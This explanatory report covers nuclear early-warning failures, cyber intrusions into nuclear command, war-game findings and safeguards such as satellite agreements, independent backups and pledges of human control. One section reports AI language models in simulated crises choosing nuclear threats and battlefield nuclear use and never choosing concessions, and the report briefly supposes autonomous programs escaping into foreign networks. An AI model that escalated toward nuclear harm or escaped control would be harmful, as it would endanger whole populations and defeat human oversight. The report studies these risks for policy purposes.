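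Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbor, Other State, was equally strong, had nuclear weapons and wanted a border region. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising there, sent in security forces and hinted at nuclear use. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen actions. The players then explained their reasoning in individual surveys. Nobody played Other State, so the teams never saw a reaction to their choices.

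The organizers randomly varied what teams knew about hacking. One group had an "exploit," a way into Other State's nuclear command that would probably work and would stop that country from launching for an unknown length of time. A second group learned that Other State had the same kind of access to their command, through a vulnerability nobody knew how to fix. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither.

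| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, although they should have used them most often if fear of losing control made states strike first. They were also the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second scenario, when 81 percent of all teams did so. Among their players, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained. Some explained that they were not sure their own weapons would work. This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's view that a government that discovers damage to its command might compromise, and is evidence against the fear that it would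 go straight to a nuclear strike.

The exploit made players bolder. In the first scenario, 45 percent of the teams with only an exploit used it. In the second, 82 percent of those teams did, as did 92 percent of the teams that had both. About 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan. Players usually said they wanted to limit Other State's ability to launch, and many thought hacking was less escalatory than the alternatives because it was covert.

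Forty-three teams wrote plans for a counterforce campaign in the second scenario. Twenty relied on hacking nuclear command, and another 19 combined hacking with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. Only four planned no hacking. One player wanted to use hacking to disable Other State's retaliation and then launch a nuclear attack, but the team refused.

Schneider and colleagues described the exploit and the vulnerability to players in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. The researchers call this overconfidence. Some teams planned to patch a flaw even after learning that nobody knew where it was. Real governments might be more skeptical because their own hackers would warn them about what could go wrong, but those hackers might also want their work used.

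Some vulnerable teams looked for ways to guarantee retaliation without central control. One authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State about this. Other teams proposed automatic retaliation. The paper takes these examples from the written plans without giving a count, so it is unclear how common the idea was.

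The game is limited evidence about failing warning. With 115 teams divided among four groups, 21 percent of one group is only about six teams. The organizers deliberately described an unusually powerful cyber weapon, which makes the restraint of vulnerable teams more impressive but may exaggerate how much an exploit would tempt a real government. The vulnerability threatened the ability to launch, not the ability to detect missiles, and teams learned of it only through an intelligence report. No team had to interpret a loss of warning data with seven minutes left to decide. The results are therefore better evidence about the days before a nuclear decision than about the last few minutes.

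### Crisis games played by AI models

Researchers have also put AI language models in the place of leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, from thirty options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent it was an accident.

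Reports of the results differ. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats of nuclear strikes. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as writing that almost all the games included the use of battlefield nuclear weapons. Attacks on the scale of a full nuclear war were rare. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession.

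Deadlines had a strong effect. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a time limit. Payne describes a model that seemed passive without a deadline but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a fixed date.

A larger test suggests caution about any single result. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. But when the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, the models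 gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases.

These studies can show that advice from such software might change with a deadline, the wording of a prompt or a second run, which matters if staff officers consult it in a crisis. The studies can't show what human leaders would do. Human teams used nuclear weapons in 9 percent of Schneider and colleagues' second scenarios, far less often than the models did in Payne's games, though the designs differ too much for a close comparison. The models in both studies are older than current ones, which may behave differently.

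### Attacks on real radars and bombers

Three recent attacks damaged warning radars or nuclear bombers, and none led to nuclear use. In each case, at least one side had no nuclear weapons, so the victim had little reason to expect a nuclear attack to follow. If the victim had put the chance of a nuclear attack at one in a million beforehand, then even damage that was 50 times as likely when such an attack was coming as when it was not would raise that chance only to one in 20,000.

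In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. A few days later, a drone targeted another near Orsk, well over 1,000 kilometers from the front. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir but little, if any, at Orsk. An American official told The Washington Post that the radars had not supported Russia's war in Ukraine and that Moscow might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. A Ukrainian official, however, said the strikes were meant to make it harder for Russia to track Ukrainian military activity.

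Russia took no visible nuclear step in response. It was holding exercises with short-range nuclear weapons at the time, but had announced them before the attacks. This is some evidence that Moscow does not apply its published conditions for nuclear use automatically. But Russia's other radars were still working, and Ukraine could not have followed up with a nuclear strike. If the United States had destroyed the same radar during a war with Russia, Moscow would have had to consider whether American missiles would follow.

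On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to attack bombers at several air bases, including one in Siberia. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but US officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which around ten were destroyed. President Vladimir Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond, and over the following days Russia fired large numbers of conventional missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raised the risk because nobody could know how that country would react.

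The attack directly reduced Russia's nuclear forces, which the radar strikes had not done. But it hardly changed what Russia would lose by waiting, because most of its warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles. Ukraine's motive was also clear, since Russia had been using the same types of bomber to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. And Moscow had days to choose its response. Russia would have far less reason to wait if a nuclear power carried out a similar attack while Russia's warning system was down.

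In the third case, Iran struck an American-built early-warning radar in Qatar after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. The radar can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometers away. Satellite images appeared to show damage, though they don't show how much of the radar still worked. Qatar, which owns the radar, has no nuclear weapons. The United States was already bombing Iran and kept fighting with conventional forces.

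The strike closely resembles one of Acton's incidental attacks, since blinding the radar could help Iranian missiles reach American bases and Gulf states. Washington does not seem to have mistaken it for anything else. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. The radar also does not cover the approaches to North America, so losing it did little to weaken the warning an American president would rely on in a nuclear attack.

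### Early decisions short of a launch

Even a leader who would never launch because of an outage might take other steps that are hard to reverse. The table lists the main ones.

| Step | What the leader gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the alert level | Weapons can leave sooner if an attack comes | Crews handle ready weapons under stress, and the opponent sees what looks like preparation for a launch |
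| Dispersing missiles, bombers or submarines | Forces are harder to destroy | The opponent may see preparation for war, and orders have to reach more places |
| Pre-delegating launch authority | Retaliation is possible even if leaders lose contact | An officer may mistake a broken link for an attack |
| Automating retaliation | Retaliation no longer depends on leaders or officers | A sensor fault could start a nuclear war |

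Some of these steps reduce the pressure to launch. If dispersing missiles lowers *L* from 9 to 1, the threshold goes back up from 92 to 99 percent, and a cautious leader might disperse them for that reason. But the opponent sees only trucks leaving their bases. If it thinks this is ten times more likely before an attack than at other times, its estimate of the chance of an attack rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If one of its satellites then failed, an outage with a ratio of 50 would raise the estimate to 34 percent, compared with 5 percent without the dispersal.

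Raising the alert level is the most common early response, and commanders can usually undo it, as they did with the American bomber alerts of 1961 and 1980. In the first scenario of the war game, a third of the teams put nuclear forces on alert and none used nuclear weapons. The danger grows if something else fails while forces are on alert. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider imagines a cyberattack on the data links or flight electronics of a nuclear bomber already on alert. The crew would have to decide quickly whether the errors were the beginning of an attack.

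Leaders can also raise the alert level because their analysis is biased. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that officials mostly gave it data that confirmed their fears. They think this contributed to the 1983 scare, when the Soviets raised the readiness of nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. More capable software would not have helped if officials had chosen its data the same way.

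Pre-delegation is harder to take back, because the message withdrawing the authority has to travel over the same damaged links. It also hands the decision to someone who knows less, since a submarine captain or missile commander who loses contact may have no satellite data and no way to ask other governments what has happened. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances, so the idea is not confined to war games.

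### Automated retaliation and automated threats

Perimeter, the Soviet backup system also known as Dead Hand, was nearly automatic but still involved people. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it tested the link to the leadership. If the link had failed, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Because Perimeter responded to explosions rather than missile warnings, a false satellite report could not trigger it. It could also reduce the pressure to launch early, because leaders could expect retaliation even if they were killed.

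Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe this as a defensive use of automation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs a similar system to deter attacks on its leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about a government that automates a threat to get away with aggression. Opponents may doubt that a leader would carry out a suicidal threat, but fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from doing so.

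They tested this idea with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European NATO member if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

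Among 800 members of the British public, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO defied it 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the other threat. They also put the chance of accidental use 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11 percent of the other group. In a second experiment with about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy Putin.

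Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament, who each read both versions. The politicians put the chance of Russian nuclear use at around 39 percent in both, but their support for defying the threat was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Unlike the public, the politicians did not expect significantly more accidents from automation.

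The experiments show that automation might help a government frighten its opponents, but not that a government with failing warning systems would choose automation. They also leave out the difficulty of convincing opponents that the system is on and that nobody can override it, when software is easy to change in secret. The British politicians gave their answers in a survey, not during an attack.

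For a state whose warning is failing, what triggers an automated launch matters more than the threat to launch. The system in the experiment would act on reports from early-warning sensors, while Perimeter waited for explosions and then left the decision to an officer. A government that automated its response because it no longer trusted its communications would need to trust its sensors even more. If an intruder had compromised both, a false report could start a launch, and nobody would be in a position to question it.

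## Which safeguards would reduce the danger

Which safeguards a government should adopt depends on which account of the danger it believes. If Acton and Talmadge are right that attacks on systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces could lead to nuclear war, governments should agree not to attack those systems or give nuclear forces their own satellites and networks. People who think cyberattacks rarely escalate see less need for new agreements and would rather spend on systems that recover quickly. Optimists about AI want better sensors and software, and enough testing to trust them. All three groups can support building forces that survive an attack and keeping a reliable way to talk to the enemy.

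| Safeguard | Failure it could prevent | Can a rival check it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hacking nuclear command | Misreading of an intrusion | Only by catching an intruder | Lost intelligence |
| Off-limits satellites | Loss of warning in a conventional war | Mostly, for physical attacks | Giving up useful military targets |
| Ban on destructive anti-satellite tests | Damage from debris | Yes | Lost testing |
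| Separate nuclear systems | Unintended damage to nuclear warning | Partly | Duplicate networks, clearer targets |
| Varied sensors and independent backups | Common-mode failure | Partly, but it need not | Money and upkeep |
| Forces that can ride out an attack | Pressure to launch early | Partly | Money, and alarm among rivals |
| Fail-safe reviews | Accidental use | No, but it need not | Staff time, slower updates |
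| Crisis communication links | Misreading of an outage or false alarm | Yes, by using them | Little money, some secrecy |
| Pledges of human control | Launch by a machine | No | Little |

### Agreements not to hack nuclear command

In 2021 the United States and Russia held initial discussions about declaring nuclear command off limits to cyber operations, according to Wan. The United States suspended its wider arms control dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the two countries have no agreement putting nuclear command off limits.

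States negotiating an agreement to limit cyber intrusions into nuclear launch networks would have to decide whether to allow spying. If the agreement banned only sabotage, a state that found foreign code in its launch network would still have to work out what the code was for, possibly during a crisis. A ban on all intrusions would make the discovery proof of a violation, but both sides would lose intelligence that might have shown them that the other was not about to launch.

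Inspectors could not verify either version of the agreement the way they count missiles, and a victim might blame the wrong country for an intrusion. Supporters can reply that states already search their own networks for intruders, so a cheater would risk discovery with every attempt. Under the agreement, a hacking unit would also need approval from someone senior enough to break an international promise before entering a foreign command network. This should prevent some careless intrusions, even if it did not stop a determined government.

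AI makes this reply less convincing. As criminals, other countries and stray autonomous programs make more attempts to break in, defenders will find more intruders that neither party sent, and each could lead to a false accusation of cheating.

The scope of a ban is a bigger problem. A ban limited to purely nuclear systems would be the easiest to accept but would reduce the danger least, because most of the danger Acton describes is in shared networks. Wan thinks new restraints are unlikely because nuclear-armed states want an advantage over one another and other states want technology to make up for their military weakness.

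Wan suggests that allies first discuss which acts they would find escalatory, then take the results to their rivals when relations improve. Talks among allies would take little effort, but rivals are the ones likely to misread each other's attacks. Governments could also update old agreements. A 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities bars each side's forces from interfering with the other's command networks in peacetime in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. That wording does not clearly cover an intruder who only copies or alters data. Norway and Russia made a comparable update in 2021, when they extended their agreement on incidents at sea to remotely operated deep-sea vehicles.

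### Satellites that are off limits

At a Nuclear Threat Initiative event in November 2026, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, summed up what governments could tell each other about certain satellites: "Don't touch these because you might start a nuclear war."

A state that wants its satellites protected has to identify them to its opponent, and an opponent planning a nuclear first strike could use that information to choose targets. This objection is serious for satellites whose nuclear role is secret, but much weaker for the large American warning satellites, because the United States openly describes their purpose and other countries can track them.

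An agreement might not need a list. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means," the satellites and other sensors they used to check compliance with arms limits. They did not name any satellites. Later treaties repeated the promise, including New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026.

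States also gain from ambiguity. If Beijing does not know which American satellites carry nuclear orders, it may hesitate to attack any of them, whereas a list of protected satellites might suggest that the others are fair targets. Supporters of a list can answer that a military under pressure in a war will attack some satellites anyway, and that if it has to guess, it may hit one that carries nuclear orders. The signatories could also state that leaving a satellite off the list does not make it a legitimate target. There is no wartime evidence on whether ambiguity causes more hesitation or more mistakes.

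The military objection is harder to answer because America's warning satellites also help defend its bases against conventional missiles. If China agreed not to attack them, it would be sparing sensors that make its own missiles less effective. It would probably want something in return, such as an American promise not to attack the naval transmitters that serve China's missile submarines. Those transmitters also serve China's attack submarines, so the US Navy would have to leave them in contact with their commanders too. Such a trade is possible, but each military would give up an advantage in a conventional war.

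A ban on attacking nuclear warning and command systems would be fairly easy to verify for physical attacks, since other countries can track missiles and approaching satellites. Victims can often locate a jammer too. But an attacker could avoid being tracked or located in these ways by hacking the ground network, and a ban on that would be as hard to verify as any other ban on hacking.

### Bans on tests and on weapons in orbit

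In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution against destructive tests of missiles fired directly from Earth at satellites. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. The resolution is not binding, but such a test would be obvious because observers in many countries can track the debris from a destroyed satellite.

The ban on missile tests that destroy satellites does little directly for missile warning, because the main American warning satellites orbit far above any that a test has destroyed. Under the ban, states may still jam satellites, test the missiles without hitting anything, and use them in a war. The resolution may be more useful as a model, because it concerns an act that everyone can see. A ban on weapons in orbit is harder to check, since a satellite built for repairs could also disable another satellite.

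China and Russia have preferred a treaty against placing weapons in space. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 123 to 52 for a resolution urging an early start to work on a treaty based on their draft, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). A more general resolution on preventing an arms race in space passed 177 to 2, with the United States and Israel against. The US announcement in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit makes an early agreement even less likely.

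The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already bans nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that countries including the United States and China lead a campaign to reaffirm it, while governments develop ways to verify that launches carry no nuclear devices. Inspecting satellites before launch could verify this, but it might also expose other military secrets.

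### Separate systems or spare ones

A state can separate its nuclear and conventional systems without other states' consent. An enemy trying to win a conventional war would then have little reason to attack the nuclear warning systems. If it attacked them anyway, the victim would have much better grounds to expect a nuclear strike.

Suppose there are 10,000 conventional wars between nuclear powers. In 100 of them, one side plans a nuclear first strike, and in 90 of those it attacks the other's warning satellites beforehand. In the other 9,900 wars, nobody plans a nuclear strike. The satellites come under attack in half of those wars if they also serve conventional forces, but in only 1 percent if they serve only nuclear missions.

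| In 10,000 wars | Shared satellites | Separate satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on satellites before a planned nuclear strike | 90 | 90 |
| Attacks on satellites with no nuclear strike planned | 4,950 | 99 |
| Chance that an attack on satellites means a nuclear strike is coming | 2% | 48% |

Separation would spare leaders about 4,850 false scares. If one scare in 100 led to nuclear use, it would prevent about 49 cases. However, Schneider's table suggests that separation could make a deliberate first strike more tempting, because the attacker would know exactly what it was hitting. An increase in planned strikes from 100 to roughly 150, or from 1 percent of wars to 1.5 percent, would cancel the benefit. An even smaller increase may be enough, because the 99 remaining scares would be far more convincing. Nobody knows the true numbers, but a government should not assume that separation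 is safer just because it reduces misreading.

A large constellation of satellites used only for nuclear missions would be very expensive, and a government that could afford only a few would give its enemy a short list of targets. A compromise would be to keep the systems that nuclear and conventional forces share and add a small, independent backup for nuclear warning and orders. An attacker planning a first strike would have to disable both, and leaders who lost the shared systems in a conventional war would still have the backup.

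The backup has to differ from the main system in its software, suppliers and communication routes as well as its satellites, or one fault could disable both. At least one path from the sensors to the command post should bypass the software that combines their data. Even an encryption upgrade could create a shared weakness if the main link and the backup both used the same new algorithm.

An independent backup is the best protection against common-mode failure, which agreements between states do not address. It also works against intruders no treaty would bind, such as criminals. Rivals don't have to verify it, because the state that pays for it also benefits from it. But crews have to maintain and practice with equipment they rarely need, and they may not discover a shared weak point until it fails, as in 1961.

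Forces that can survive an attack make waiting less risky, even when warning fails. Other states can't verify a promise to wait, because missiles in silos can always be launched early. But they can see how many silos a state has, and a state that relied mainly on submarines would have less reason to launch on warning.

Survivable forces are expensive, and they may alarm other governments. China's build-up, for example, could make Beijing less afraid of a disarming strike but give Washington more to worry about. This safeguard also depends on submarines staying hidden and in radio contact. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, raises the possibility that future AI could make submarines easy to find. If that happened, the United States would lose its main reason to wait before responding to a warning of attack.

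### Reviews that look for AI

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The United States completed one in 1992, and Congress ordered another in 2021. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that every nuclear-armed state needs reviews that cover AI.

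Williams thinks reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as earlier ones could, that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment remains central. A review would need both people who build advanced AI and nuclear operators, because the builders generally do not understand nuclear operations and many operators do not understand advanced AI.

Reviewers could base some tests on past failures. They could feed a realistic training scenario, like the one in 1979, into an isolated copy of the fusion software and check whether it detected that no sensor station had sent the data. They could disconnect a radar and check whether the confidence scores fell. They could also trace which reports reach the president after passing through AI, including those from intelligence systems outside NC3. Williams notes that AI already supports intelligence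 analysis, targeting and cyber operations, so a review limited to the launch system would miss much of its influence. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan add in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that some contractors and subcontractors are likely to use AI when they build nuclear equipment.

Periodic reviews can become outdated because software changes between them. A model that passed in January may behave differently after an update in March, so engineers would have to repeat the most important tests after every update. That would delay security patches just as AI is helping attackers find flaws faster. Governments will also keep the findings secret, since a list of weaknesses would help an enemy. Rivals therefore can't tell how good a review was, but the review reduces the risk of an accident even if they doubt its quality.

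### Crisis communication links

When a warning satellite stops transmitting, leaders can ask the other side about it. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement still applies to Russia, but the United States has no comparable agreement with China.

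A call would be most useful in the hours after an outage, before any alarm. After an alarm, the president's seven minutes in Blair's timeline would leave little time to reach a foreign leader and judge whether the answer is honest. The other side might also not take the call, as when China's defense minister declined one from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A message can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it, as happened with Russia's radar crews in 1995.

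A crisis link between leaders has to keep working during a conflict. If it runs through the satellites or networks under attack, it may fail just when leaders need it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict or escalation through its CATALINK project. The hotline between Washington and Moscow carries text instead of speech, which gives some protection against an AI imitation of a leader's voice, but someone who broke its encryption could still forge messages.

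Two older arrangements for exchanging military information, the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty, collapsed or deteriorated as relations between Russia and the West worsened, according to Wan. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security. Such a system could let one government warn the other about an autonomous program that had escaped into foreign networks. It would help with nuclear warning only if the people watching for missiles also received the alerts.

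### Human control and the information behind it

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, but that it showed both countries had the same intent.

The United States had already made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment in a joint paper that year. According to Su and colleagues, the United States included this language in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but dropped it by November,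 after allies indicated that the subject needed much more discussion. They also report that the language reappeared in 2024 in a non-binding document that more than 60 countries endorsed, including Pakistan but not China.

The word "informing" matters because the president never sees the missiles and relies on officers' assessment of whether an attack is under way, who launched it and what the options are. AI could shape every part of that assessment. In the earlier crisis example, software that left out a second sensor's report of no missiles would raise the apparent chance of an attack from 9 to 91 percent. The president would still have complete control over the launch, but would be basing the decision on an estimate ten times too high.

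A pledge that humans will make the launch decision prevents a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but a machine could still mislead the person who decides. Williams also questions whether human control means much if AI makes events move so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up. A human in the chain still adds some protection, as Petrov did in 1983. But Petrov had reasons to doubt the attack warning, and more convincing software might have removed them.

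Supporters of the American pledge never intended it to keep AI out of missile warning. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that reading it as "no AI in NC3" was "profoundly wrong" and that AI would be hugely beneficial for early warning. His view fits the optimists' case, but because the pledge allows AI in missile warning, safety there depends on testing and independent sensors, which the pledge does not guarantee.

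Even the broader wording is vague, since an officer who approves whatever the software displays would count as a human in the loop. Su and colleagues call for discussion of how much human control is necessary and of clear limits on the extent and form of AI use in nuclear systems. One concrete rule would require officers to check directly with the sensor crews, without going through the fusion software, before reporting high confidence in an attack. A government could test its own compliance in exercises, but rivals could not test it because, as Vaddi notes, countries keep secret how they integrate AI into their militaries.

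American law adds little on this point. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. That clause concerns weapons and orders more than the warning that precedes them. A 2023 bill to deny federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control did not pass. The 2022 promise is a policy, so a later administration can change it without Congress.

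### Where the UN talks stood in late 2026

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The nonbinding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ensuring that these systems would never initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own.

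The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained. Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control over nuclear decisions, so they were not rejecting that principle. The resolution goes further than their pledges because it covers entire command systems and calls for published policies. RSIS still sees value in it as a platform for talks. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but by early December the result of any new vote had not been widely reported.

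Governments are at least discussing military AI. In June 2026 UN members and nongovernmental organizations met in Geneva for the first such discussion under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare 2026). The UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a center on AI and security that summer, with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In October the institute announced a forum on military AI, but its director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News.

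At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it.
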